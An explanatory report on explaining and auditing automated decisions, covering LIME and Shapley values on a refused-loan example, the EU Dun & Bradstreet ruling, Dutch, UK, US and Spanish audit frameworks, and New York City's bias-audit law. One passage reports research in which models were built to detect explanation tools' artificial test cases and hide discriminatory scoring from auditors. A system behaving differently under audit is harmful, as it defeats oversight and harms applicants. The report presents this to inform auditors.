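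The guidance sets an organisation six tasks:

1. Choose which types of explanation to give first, and record why. Rationale and responsibility should normally be among them.
2. Collect and prepare data in a form that people can still understand. Staff who label training examples should record their reasons, such as why an x-ray shows a tumour.
3. Choose a model that is interpretable enough for its use, with reliable tools for extracting reasons if it is not.
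4. Translate the statistical results into everyday reasons.
5. Train the staff who will use the results.
6. Present the explanation in layers, with the most relevant information first.

The right choice in the first task depends on the sector, the impact of the decision, the data, the urgency and the audience. A patient whose scan suggests cancer may mostly want to know that the system is reliable and what happens next. A borrower has more use for the rationale because she can change her spending. In recruitment, applicants also need the fairness explanation because the training data may reflect past prejudice.

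The ICO and the Turing Institute allowed an organisation to withhold some details from an explanation, such as the weight of each factor, if it recorded its justification. They did not think the explanations they described would normally reveal source code or trade secrets. They accepted stronger limits on explanations in fraud detection, where a full account could help people cheat. Organisations should still be open by default, and an auditor can ask to see the reasons for withholding anything.

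### Six explanations of one refused loan

Take a bank whose software predicts each applicant's chance of default and automatically refuses anyone above 15%. One applicant owes more than half her credit card limit and missed a payment in the past year. The software puts her risk at 32%. The bank could give her all six explanations:

| Type | Process: how the bank runs the system | Outcome: what happened in her case |
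|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How it chose a model that it could explain | Her risk was 32%, above the 15% limit, because of her card balance and missed payment |
| Responsibility | Who built, approved and manages the model, including any supplier | Whom to ask for a human review, how long it takes and what the reviewer will consider |
| Data | Where the training records came from and how the bank checked them | The balance and payment record it used, and who supplied them |
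| Fairness | Which fairness measures it chose, and its test results | Whether a similar applicant of another sex or ethnicity would have had the same answer |
| Safety and performance | How it tests and monitors accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | How uncertain the 32% is, and whether the system was working properly at the time |
| Impact | How it assessed the effects of refusals on customers and society | What the refusal means for her, and what might lead to a different result |

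The data explanation may be the most useful to her if the missed payment belongs to somebody else, because she can dispute that fact without understanding the model. The performance explanation can give her the model's error rate but can't show whether the model was wrong about her, and it describes the bank's tests more than it proves the system is safe. The guidance also contains an error in one of its examples of how to measure accuracy, "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives". Higher precision means that a smaller share of the people flagged are false positives, so a bank that repeated the example would be describing the wrong kind of mistake to applicants.

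The bank could write most of the table from its own records, but the reasons for her particular result have to come from the model and are much harder to obtain and check.

### How software produces a reason

Suppose the bank's model uses only those two facts about an applicant. Its predictions then fit in a small table:

| Predicted risk of default | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
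| Card balance up to half the limit | 4% | 12% |
| Card balance over half the limit | 8% | 32% |

A model this small is inherently interpretable, meaning a person can read the reasons directly from it. Each problem alone adds a little risk, and the two together add a lot. The ICO and the Turing Institute also count regression formulas and decision rules as interpretable, and ask organisations that use social or demographic data to consider interpretable models. A model with hundreds of inputs may be a "black box" whose workings nobody can follow, and the organisation then needs a separate tool to extract reasons. Readers can use the small table to check what those tools would report.

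**Local surrogate models** approximate the black box near a single case. The best-known tool, LIME, makes many altered copies of an application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. If it gave all four combinations in the table equal weight, the best-fitting formula would start from zero and add 12 percentage points for a high balance and 16 for a missed payment. It would put the applicant at 28%, compared with the model's 32%, and someone with only a missed payment at 16%, just over the limit. The applicant would conclude that paying down her card could not get her the loan, but if she did, the model would put her risk at 12% and approve her. Different weights would shift the error between cases but not remove it, because a formula that adds the two problems together can't represent the extra risk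 from having both.

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. The tool SHAP uses them to divide a prediction among the facts behind it. In the notation of a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, slightly simplified, the value for fact *j* is:

*φ*(*j*) = sum over all *S* of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

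Here *n* is the number of facts, *S* is any set of facts that leaves out *j* (including the empty set), and |*S*| is the number of facts in it. *v*(*S*) is the model's average prediction for people who share the applicant's facts in *S*. The second bracket is the change in that average when *j* is added to *S*, and the first bracket weights each change so that the formula gives the average change over every order in which one could learn the facts.

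Two facts can be considered in two orders, each with a weight of one half. Suppose half of the bank's applicants have high balances, half have missed a payment, and the two are unrelated. The average prediction is 14% for all applicants, 20% for those with a high balance, 22% for those with a missed payment, and 32% for those with both. The 20% is the average of 8%, for people with a high balance and no missed payment, and 32%, for people with both.

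- Card balance: ½ × (20 − 14) + ½ × (32 − 22) = 8 points
- Missed payment: ½ × (22 − 14) + ½ × (32 − 20) = 10 points

The two values add up to 18 points, the gap between the applicant's 32% and the average of 14%. The bank could truthfully report the missed payment as the larger factor. But if only a tenth of applicants had high balances, the average would be 9.2%, and the same calculation would give 14.4 points to the card balance and 8.4 to the missed payment. The main reason for her refusal would change even though she and the model stayed the same. An auditor who receives a list of Shapley values should therefore ask which group the bank compared the applicant with.

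The values are also a poor guide to what she should do next. Subtracting the missed payment's 10 points from 32% leaves 22%, which suggests that the bank would have refused her even without the missed payment, but the model would have put her risk at 8%. The number of sets also doubles with each extra fact and passes a million at 20, so tools for larger models usually have to approximate the values.

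**Counterfactual explanations** describe a change that would have produced a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, proposed them as a way around the legal and technical barriers to explaining a complex model's inner workings. The applicant has two counterfactuals, because she would have got the loan with no missed payment (8%) or with a lower card balance (12%). Both are true, but she can act only on the second now, so it matters to her which one the bank reports. A counterfactual also leaves most of the model undisclosed, which suits the bank, but an auditor would need many of them to learn how the model treats applicants in general.

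### Evidence on faithfulness, agreement and use

An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors the model actually used. Popoola and Sheppard, who surveyed more than 300 publications from 2016 to 2025, report that researchers have deliberately manipulated both SHAP and LIME to hide discrimination. This works because both tools test a model on artificial combinations of facts. A developer can build a model that detects these artificial cases and applies a neutral rule to them, but scores real applicants by race. Another trick, known as fairwashing, is to show the auditor a separate, fair-looking model that imitates the original. The experiments do not measure how often lenders attempt such deception. The weakness is still serious for audits, because the organisation being audited usually controls both the model and the explanation tool.

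Popoola and Sheppard also argue that tools that study a finished model from outside can never certify that it reasons in the same way about every group. In their hypothetical example, two borrowers differ only in their protected group. The model approves both, so comparing approval rates reveals nothing wrong, even though the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. An auditor can at least test a stated reason by changing that fact in the application, rerunning the model and checking whether the decision changes. This would catch the surrogate's mistake about the card balance, but it would not rule out other reasons for the decision.

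Explanations of the same decision can also disagree. LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs can produce different reasons. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026), an independent researcher's case study, describes an unnamed fraud detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day. The system was 98.46% accurate, yet 23% of its decisions fell below Pathak's threshold for an adequate explanation on the day auditors arrived. Half of the explanation score depends on how much of a prediction the top factors account for, 30% on agreement between SHAP and LIME, and 20% on consistency over time. The 23% figure therefore doesn't show how often the two tools contradicted each other, and a different formula or threshold would have changed it. As one person's account of one system, the study is at most a warning that accurate predictions can come with poor explanations.

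In citizen juries that the ICO helped to commission, most participants wanted AI decisions explained in much the same way as human ones, in settings where a human would usually give an explanation. This is evidence of what people want, but it does not show whether explanations help them contest decisions. Finding out would require comparing people who received explanations with people who did not, to see whether explanations led more of those wrongly refused to appeal and win. The comparison should include people who gave up, because a plausible but false reason can discourage a justified appeal.

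### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

An Austrian customer's request for an explanation reached the EU's highest court. A mobile phone operator had refused the customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency appealed, citing trade secrets.

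In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained enough. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal. The agency disclosed nothing more after the judgment, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce it. CK went to another court, whose expert thought the agency should disclose the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

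In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the decision-making mechanism and its result. The court reasoned that the information is meant to let people express a view and contest the decision, and it used Recital 71 to interpret the binding articles. This is close to Selbst and Powles's argument. The judgment largely refutes the claim that the GDPR required only a general description, although the right still applies only to solely automated decisions.

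The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't refuse to explain its system on the grounds that it is too complicated. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The refused borrower's counterfactuals would provide this information, but her Shapley values of 10 and 8 points would not. The agency also had to explain the difference between the good score it had sent CK and the profile that led to the refusal.

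The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a general rule, denied access where it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

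An examiner who holds the formula can check whether the plain explanation is true, which the applicant cannot do alone. But checking takes time and expertise. More than five years after the Austrian judgment in CK's favour, the courts were still working out how to enforce it. The ruling does not bind UK courts. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to explanation for some high-risk systems.

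### What the UK's 2026 draft asks for

The UK rules that replaced Article 22 in February 2026 require organisations to give people "information about decisions" that software alone has made about them, if the effects are significant. The ICO consulted on draft guidance about the rules from 31 March to 29 May 2026. In the draft chapter *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO interprets "information about decisions" as information about the actual outcome, and tells organisations not to simply repeat their privacy notices. Under the draft, organisations should therefore give people an account of the specific decision without waiting to be asked. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi could not find a requirement for such an account in the GDPR.

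The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) sets out three points at which organisations have to inform people. They have to give general information about the system when they collect personal data, and again if someone asks to see their data. They also have to explain the specific decision when they make it. In the ICO's example, an online retailer tells new customers that it will use their past behaviour, their transactions and a credit check to decide whether to offer credit, and links to further detail. When customers shop, it shows them short notices explaining how it will use particular purchases. All of this information has to be in plain language, without overly technical accounts of algorithms or code.

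The ICO suggests that someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. In its letter to the refused borrower, the bank could say that it used her card balance and the past 12 months of her payment record, that both raised her predicted risk, and that this put her over the limit. The bank must also tell her how to give her view, get a human review and contest the result. The ICO adds that organisations should disclose whether data from another company influenced the decision, information that would have been useful to CK.

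The most useful recommendation for auditors is that the system should keep an audit trail of the key decision points and the factors considered at each one. The organisation should also understand why the system rejected any alternatives it considered. An auditor could compare these records with the letters sent to applicants. The ICO says organisations should be able to verify the results, but the chapter sets no test of whether a stated factor influenced the model. The bank could still name either the missed payment or the card balance as the main reason, depending on the comparison group it chose.

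The draft is also narrower than the 2020 guidance. If a loan officer is meaningfully involved in the refusal, the new duty does not apply, and the applicant must rely on the general data protection principles. The fuller advice on explaining such decisions is still in the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*. The ICO placed that guidance under review after Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the new guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

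## Methods written by public audit offices and European data protection authorities, 2020–2026

A national audit office checks how its government spends public money and runs its programmes. Unlike the ICO, it can examine software that uses no personal data, but it mostly deals with public bodies. The Dutch audit office, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), audits ministries' annual reports to assess each minister's accountability for spending, operational management and policy results (Irrgang, 2021, *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*). When the Court turned to algorithms in 2020, it therefore wanted to know what ministries used them for and how well they controlled them. Data protection authorities in Spain and elsewhere in Europe started from the GDPR, and their methods focus more on the people whose data an organisation uses.

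### The Dutch framework of 2021

For *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked ministries to report algorithms that made predictions or recommended actions and that substantially affected government decisions. The Court counted 86, of which 29 made decisions automatically. No more than 10% were technically sophisticated, and almost no ministry had a full list of its own algorithms.

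The Court was too reassuring when it concluded that only algorithms for simple administrative tasks, with no effect on private citizens, made automatic decisions. A year later it audited four algorithms that partly decided who received housing benefit, a state pension or business support, or who was fit to drive. The ministries had chosen which algorithms to report in 2021, and the Court had not checked whether their lists were complete.

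Officials told the Court that they wanted a common standard, and it wrote one from existing rules, including the GDPR and the international information security standard ISO/IEC 27002. The framework has 63 questions, each paired with a risk:

| Area | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | 8 | Does the algorithm have a defined purpose? Has the organisation documented its agreements with suppliers? |
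| Model and data | 24 | Are the data representative? Do checks of input against output show that no cases went missing? |
| Privacy | 15 | Is there a data protection impact assessment? Is the logic clear enough to the people affected? |
| IT general controls | 16 | Who can change the code? Do access rights end when an employee leaves? |

A fifth perspective, ethics, applies across the other four. Auditors first answer seven general questions, such as whether the algorithm learns from data and whether it acts without human involvement, and use the answers to decide which of the 63 apply.

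Some of the questions are technical, such as those about target leakage, where a model's inputs already contain the answer it is supposed to predict. Suppose a benefits office trains a fraud model on files with a field that investigators fill in only after they confirm fraud. The model will do very well in tests and badly on new claims, where the field is empty. The IT questions are more familiar to financial auditors, but they affect the rest of the audit. If any employee can alter the code, last month's test results may not apply to the program in use today.

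The Court tested the framework on three algorithms: a decision tree that selected applications for extra checks, a system that detected unusual objects for inspectors, and facial recognition at the entrance to a site. Two of the three owners could not prove that they had their IT risks under control, partly because officials assumed, without knowing, that an outside supplier had proper controls.

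One agency in the trial had, unusually, designed its algorithm to tell staff that an application had a problem but not what the problem was. It wanted them to investigate for themselves and not just accept the software's answer. This may make human review more genuine, but it also prevents staff from telling applicants why the software flagged their applications.

### Nine algorithms in use

The Netherlands Court of Audit published its first full audit with the framework, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, on 18 May 2022. Each of the nine algorithms came from a different organisation. Three met all the basic requirements and six did not.

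The Algemene Rekenkamer's full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), explains how the auditors selected algorithms. They started from the 2021 inventory and added cases from other surveys, the national ombudsman and the press. They chose algorithms that had large effects on people or businesses and that they thought most likely to be used improperly, while covering several policy fields and techniques. They warned that the results could not be generalised to the whole of government because they had looked for risky cases.

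They also considered only algorithms in current use, which excluded the most notorious one, a risk model that the tax authority's benefits department had used from April 2013 to select applications for manual checks. The department stopped using it in July 2020 because it did not meet the GDPR's requirements. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

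To score the nine algorithms, the auditors asked each organisation to explain how it had reduced each risk and to supply documents as evidence. At least two auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They sent their assessment to the organisation for comment, then revised it. If a control was ineffective, the auditors rated the remaining risk as high unless the context or other safeguards justified a lower rating. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any of the main elements, so good privacy protection could not make up for poor access control.

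| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result and main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Met the requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Met the requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may need checking | Met the requirements |
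| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores applications for COVID-19 business support | Did not: IT controls |
| Benefits department | Helps assess applications for housing benefit | Did not: IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | Did not: IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Did not: no bias checks or privacy assessment, more data than needed, IT controls |
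| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Did not: poor agreements with its supplier, IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Did not: poor agreements with its supplier, no privacy assessment, IT controls |

The three systems that passed were all technically simple. The two complex ones, used for crime forecasts and passport photographs, failed. None of the nine was both complex and able to decide cases automatically.

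Weak IT controls were the most common failure. None of the six organisations that failed could show that only the right staff had access to the data and the algorithm, or could change the algorithm. This was the main problem at three of them. The Court had reported similar weaknesses in government IT for years. The weakness is serious because someone could alter an algorithm without authority, but it is not evidence that any of the three treated applicants wrongly.

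Outsourcing caused a different problem at the identity office, whose contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. The office did not know which variables the supplier's software used, so it could not check whether the software rejected more photographs of people of some nationalities. In 2021 the Court had written that algorithms were not a black box to an independent auditor, but in this case even the office responsible for the algorithm could not see how it worked. By contrast, the collection agency that passed had a written agreement with the vehicle registration authority about the quality of its service, and regularly monitored its performance.

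Most of the nine organisations also did not check for bias, and some lacked the expertise to do so. Six of the algorithms used no variables such as nationality or close substitutes for it. The police system was one of them, but it learned from historical crime data. If officers had watched some neighbourhoods more closely in the past, they would have recorded more crime there, and the forecasts could direct officers there again. The Court gave a similar example from welfare. If investigators once concentrated on people who hid that they lived with a partner, a model built from their records will be better at finding that kind of fraud. If women commit most of it, the model will direct more checks at women.

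The Court relied on documents, interviews, its staff's observations during those interviews, and access to the models, without measuring these effects itself. It concluded that it could not rule out bias. The audit mainly examined governance, with some technical inspection, so an algorithm could pass without anyone having compared its results for different groups.

The Court looked most closely at the business support scheme, which gave money to firms that lost income during the pandemic. The software compared each application with other government records, such as tax returns. It automatically approved applications it rated as low risk, and those firms had their money within five days. Applications that were large, complex or showed signs of misuse went to an official, with advice from the software about what to check. Only an official could refuse a claim. After the agency found misuse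 by a firm, it checked all that firm's later applications by hand.

The software could therefore harm an honest firm mainly by delaying its payment or by influencing the official. An examiner would want to know how many firms the software sent for manual checks and how many of those were entitled to the money. The agency used its experience to improve later versions but had not analysed the differences between what firms applied for and what it awarded. The Court could not tell whether the agency had approved and refused the right applications.

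### What the government did with the findings

The State Secretary for Digitisation asked the departments' own information and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms while the organisations fixed the shortcomings. Based on their assessments, she concluded that existing measures controlled the risks well enough for the time being. She promised to work further with each organisation and to write to parliament before the summer recess.

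Several of the organisations examined in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) rejected some or all of the conclusions about them. The Court answered that its criteria came from existing law and standards. The replies from the police and the migration service particularly worried the Court because they did not fit with what the State Secretary had promised to do. It could only recommend that the responsible minister ask them to address the risks.

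Parliament's digital affairs committee sent written questions on 8 June 2022. The State Secretary had still not answered them on 29 September, according to *Rappel* (2022), a reminder from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. She replied on 7 October (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022).

The Court also warned that switching algorithms off has drawbacks. The benefits department's old risk model had matched the number of manual checks to the staff available, and without it the department needed more people to check applications. The concern about workload is fair, but it is a weak defence of a model that used nationality unlawfully.

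Later evidence does not clearly show how much progress was made. In a letter about the Interior Ministry's budget, the Algemene Rekenkamer repeated that the government's use of algorithms needed to improve. When members of parliament asked what share of central government's algorithms failed the criteria, it replied that it could not estimate this because there was no central overview. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (July 2024) reported the data protection authority's warning that government agencies still widely used "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminated against citizens.

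In October 2024 the Court published findings on AI in central government. According to Dutch News (2024), 70 departments and agencies were using AI-based systems, and 82 of the systems had regulatory and compliance roles. Most systems were in the "minimal risk" class, but the Court said they could still pose risks, particularly to privacy. These figures provide an inventory but do not show how many of the systems would pass the 2021 framework.

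### Machine learning in the audit offices' methods

The Dutch framework covers everything from simple decision rules to machine learning. Norway's audit office led a more specialised project with data scientists from the Finnish, German, Dutch and UK offices. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, an article in the audit offices' international journal, presents their joint white paper as a response to the shortage of guidance for public auditors. The five offices drew on scientific findings, pilot audits and their experience with ordinary software projects, according to *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Germany's Bundesrechnungshof.

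The AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* contains a catalogue of audit topics, organised by risk, with methods for testing each one. A spreadsheet guides auditors through the work. The paper is intended for auditors who know some quantitative methods but are not experts on machine learning.

*How to audit artificial intelligence models*, from the UK's National Audit Office (NAO), warns that developers often concentrate on improving a particular performance figure and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. This was one of the problems that the five offices wanted auditors to look for. Developers are also rarely responsible for the decisions, and they may not communicate well with the people who are. For example, a benefits manager might assume that a model treats men and women alike, when its developer was only asked to make it find more fraud. An auditor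 could discover this by comparing the manager's written requirements with the quantity the developer chose to optimise.

At first, auditors had few systems to use the method on, because the NAO's auditors came across few machine learning models in public decision-making. The partners have since updated the catalogue, and Brazil's audit office has joined them. According to the NAO's *AI auditing tool*, the catalogue now covers topics from governance and data quality to change control and monitoring in live use, and a helper tool lists the controls auditors should expect for each risk.

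The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the framework *Artificial Intelligence* in June 2021. It sets out 31 practices under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each practice comes with questions, audit procedures and the types of evidence to collect.

GAO wants agencies to test each component separately and then the system as a whole. For example, a passport office's software might measure a photograph's brightness accurately and find the edges of a face reliably, but still reject too many good photographs because somebody had set the brightness limit too high. Testing the components would miss this mistake, but counting the good photographs rejected would reveal it.

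Like the ICO, GAO tells agencies to set limits on drift in advance. It also tells them to identify the conditions, if any, under which they may expand the system beyond its current use. None of the 63 Dutch questions deals with expansion in this way, although a tool that works for one benefit may well fail for another. GAO tells agencies to define performance measures that are precise, consistent and reproducible, but lets them choose the measures. As with the ICO's framework, an auditor may therefore be checking an agency against a standard that the agency set itself.

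### Checklists for data protection authorities

The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, published its *Audit Requirements for Personal Data Processing Activities involving AI* in January 2021. The document lists control objectives, with specific controls under each. The objectives concern the AI component's identity, its purpose, the basis of its design, the management of its data, and its verification and validation. Bias controls are in the part on data. The requirements cover data processing that includes an AI component, so an auditor who follows them examines the component as part of a wider use of personal data.

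Many of the same objectives appear in the later *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2024), written for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Galdon Clavell, an outside expert, submitted it in January 2023, and the Board published it in June 2024 with a notice that it did not necessarily reflect the Board's official position.

The audit begins with a model card, which also covers the arrangements for appeal. The auditor then draws a system map to show how the model fits into the larger technology and the decision-making process. Next, the auditor analyses where bias could enter, tests for it and can also run an adversarial audit, which examines the system from outside. The last step is a report.

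Galdon Clavell adds detailed questions for a supervisory authority's investigation, tied to articles of the GDPR. Investigators should check, for example, whether a digital signature protects the code, whether the organisation compared the AI with less intrusive options, and whether it has defined situations where nobody should use the tool. They should also check whether it has a policy for keeping a sample of training data for audits. Without such a sample, an examiner may be unable to find out how a bias arose.

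The checklist divides a system's life into three main stages: *pre-processing*, when developers prepare data and train the algorithm; *in-processing*, when the model produces results; and *post-processing*, when people use those results and feel the effects. The ICO used these terms somewhat differently, for three kinds of technical correction. Most of the audit work concerns the first and last stages, because a model with excellent test scores can still do harm once an organisation uses it. The auditor records on the model card which fairness measures the developers used, which protected groups they considered, and the rates of impact for each group, both in the laboratory and in operation.

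An invented benefits system shows why the stages need separate figures. Groups A and B each submit 1,000 claims:

| Stage | What the auditor measures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Share of past fraud investigations in the training data | 30% | 70% |
| In-processing | Claims that the model flags | 100 (10%) | 150 (15%) |
| Post-processing | Claims that staff stop after a flag | 20 (2%) | 60 (6%) |

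The model flags group B one and a half times as often as group A, and staff stop 40% of the flagged claims from group B but only 20% of those from group A, so people in group B are three times as likely to lose their payments. A test of the model alone would miss the difference in staff decisions. These figures don't prove discrimination, because more of the claims from group B might be ineligible. The auditor would have to review a sample of files from both groups, including claims that the model did not flag.

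Galdon Clavell acknowledges that auditing an existing system does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist. Her questions partly make up for this, since investigators must look for evidence that the organisation considered alternatives. By the time of an audit, however, the organisation has usually paid for the system and has a reason to defend it.

### Access, powers and published audits

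The organisations in the Netherlands Court of Audit's 2022 audit let its staff inspect the models, and the auditors could usually explain in outline how the models worked. But a public body can't give auditors material it doesn't have, as the passport photograph system showed. Experts at a GAO forum recommended that agencies give outside assessors a copy of the model or its code, along with test results and logs of changes. An agency would need a contract with its supplier that gives it the right to share this material.

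A private auditor who follows Galdon Clavell's checklist depends on the developers to supply information and correct the system map. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand the personal data and other information it needs for an investigation. It can also order changes and impose fines, while an audit office has to persuade ministers and parliament. But the authority's investigation may be narrower, because it is looking for breaches of the GDPR. If a back-up system broke, for example, the authority would be concerned with any risk to personal data, but an audit office would also care about delayed pensions.

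The Dutch framework has the fullest public record of use, which includes the names of the organisations and a verdict on each of nine algorithms. GAO used practices from its framework in a 2024 audit of AI for cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security. It has also suggested, in *Artificial intelligence*, that the practices could help the Department of Veterans Affairs.

Eticas, an organisation that Galdon Clavell founded, carried out an adversarial audit of RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. The Eticas Foundation's *Automating (in)justice?* describes it as the first adversarial audit of an AI system in European criminal justice. Like other empirical audits, an adversarial audit does not require access to the model.

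## New York City's compulsory bias audits, 2021–2025

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the software favours people of each sex and race, and the employer puts the figures on its website. The audit consists entirely of this comparison between groups, which the Netherlands Court of Audit could omit and still pass an algorithm. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) describe the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

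The city council passed the law in November 2021 and left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department went through three versions of its rules and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

### Which tools need an audit

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, category, ranking or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in screening people. It applies at any stage of hiring, but only to people who have applied for a particular job or are up for promotion, so a tool that searches a CV bank for people to invite to apply doesn't need an audit.

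The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law in two further ways. First, the law covers a tool only if a computer helped choose the model's inputs or their weights, so a program that searches CVs for keywords chosen by the employer is exempt, even if the keywords put women at a disadvantage. Second, the law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

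Whether an employer needs an audit can depend on how heavily it weights a tool's score relative to its other hiring criteria. An employer that gives the score 30% and two interviews 35% each doesn't need an audit, but one that gives the same tool's score 30% and five other criteria 14% each does, because the score then outweighs every other criterion. Applicants can't see these weights, so in practice each employer decides whether the law applies to it. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes the law's narrow definition to industry lobbying and concludes that it led most companies to consider their tools exempt.

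### The impact ratio

For a tool that gives a yes or a no, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Say a tool selects 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 36 of 90 from group B:

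| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Group B | 90 | 36 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Group B with one fewer selected | 90 | 35 | 38.9% | 0.78 |

The auditor does this separately for the sexes, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for the fourteen combinations of the two.

For tools that score applicants, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the highest one. The department first proposed comparing average scores. Filippi and colleagues, in *Local Law 144* (2023), argue that neither method can reliably detect bias, because each ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They show this with theoretical examples and real recruitment data.

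Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00, so the employer's published audit would show no difference between the sexes. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, of whom 18 are men and two are women, the ratio of interview rates is 2% ÷ 18%, or 0.11.

### A threshold the law leaves out

The four-fifths rule treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, whether or not the impact is intentional. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. In the worked case, a single rejection moves the tool across the 0.8 threshold.

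*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. Groves and colleagues explain that a ratio below the rule's threshold can attract regulators' attention and often needs further justification to be lawful, while a ratio above it doesn't rule out a discrimination claim. Critics have called the threshold an arbitrary compromise with no empirical basis.

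New York City took its formula from the federal guidelines but set no minimum ratio. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, though it might breach discrimination law. The department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

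Employers do have to publish a good deal. Before using the tool, they must post:

- the date of the latest audit and the date they began to use the tool
- the source of the audit data, with an explanation
- the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios
- the number of people whose sex or race is unknown

Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using an automated tool, and state which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. The notice must explain how to request another selection process or a disability accommodation. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not require employers to offer another selection process, so a candidate who objects to the tool may be able to avoid it only by not applying.

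The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or supplier or have a financial stake in either. But the city doesn't approve or list auditors, and audited companies can choose and pay their own. During the consultation, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that the law defined the ratio but not the procedures for an adequate audit.

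### Small groups and missing people

An impact ratio doesn't show whether a gap could be due to chance. In the worked case, if the tool treated the two groups alike, a gap of ten percentage points or more would still arise by chance about 11% of the time, according to a standard significance test. With one fewer selection from group B, the ratio falls below the four-fifths line, but the probability is still about 8%. Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With ten times as many applicants and the same 50% and 40% selection rates, the ratio is still 0.80, but the probability falls below one in a million.

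The ratio can also look reassuring when the evidence of a difference is strong. If a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.96, but chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 times. The city requires only the ratio, but an auditor should report a significance test with it, because the ratio measures the size of a gap and not how likely chance would be to produce it.

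Ratios for small groups are unstable. In the department's example for a yes-or-no tool, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives a ratio of 0.79, the only one below 0.8. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. Intersectional ratios often have this weakness, but they can also reveal differences that the broader ratios don't show. In the department's example for a scored tool, which rates applicants for "culture fit", the ratio is 0.82 for women as a whole but 0.33 for Asian women, though the latter is based on only 12 people.

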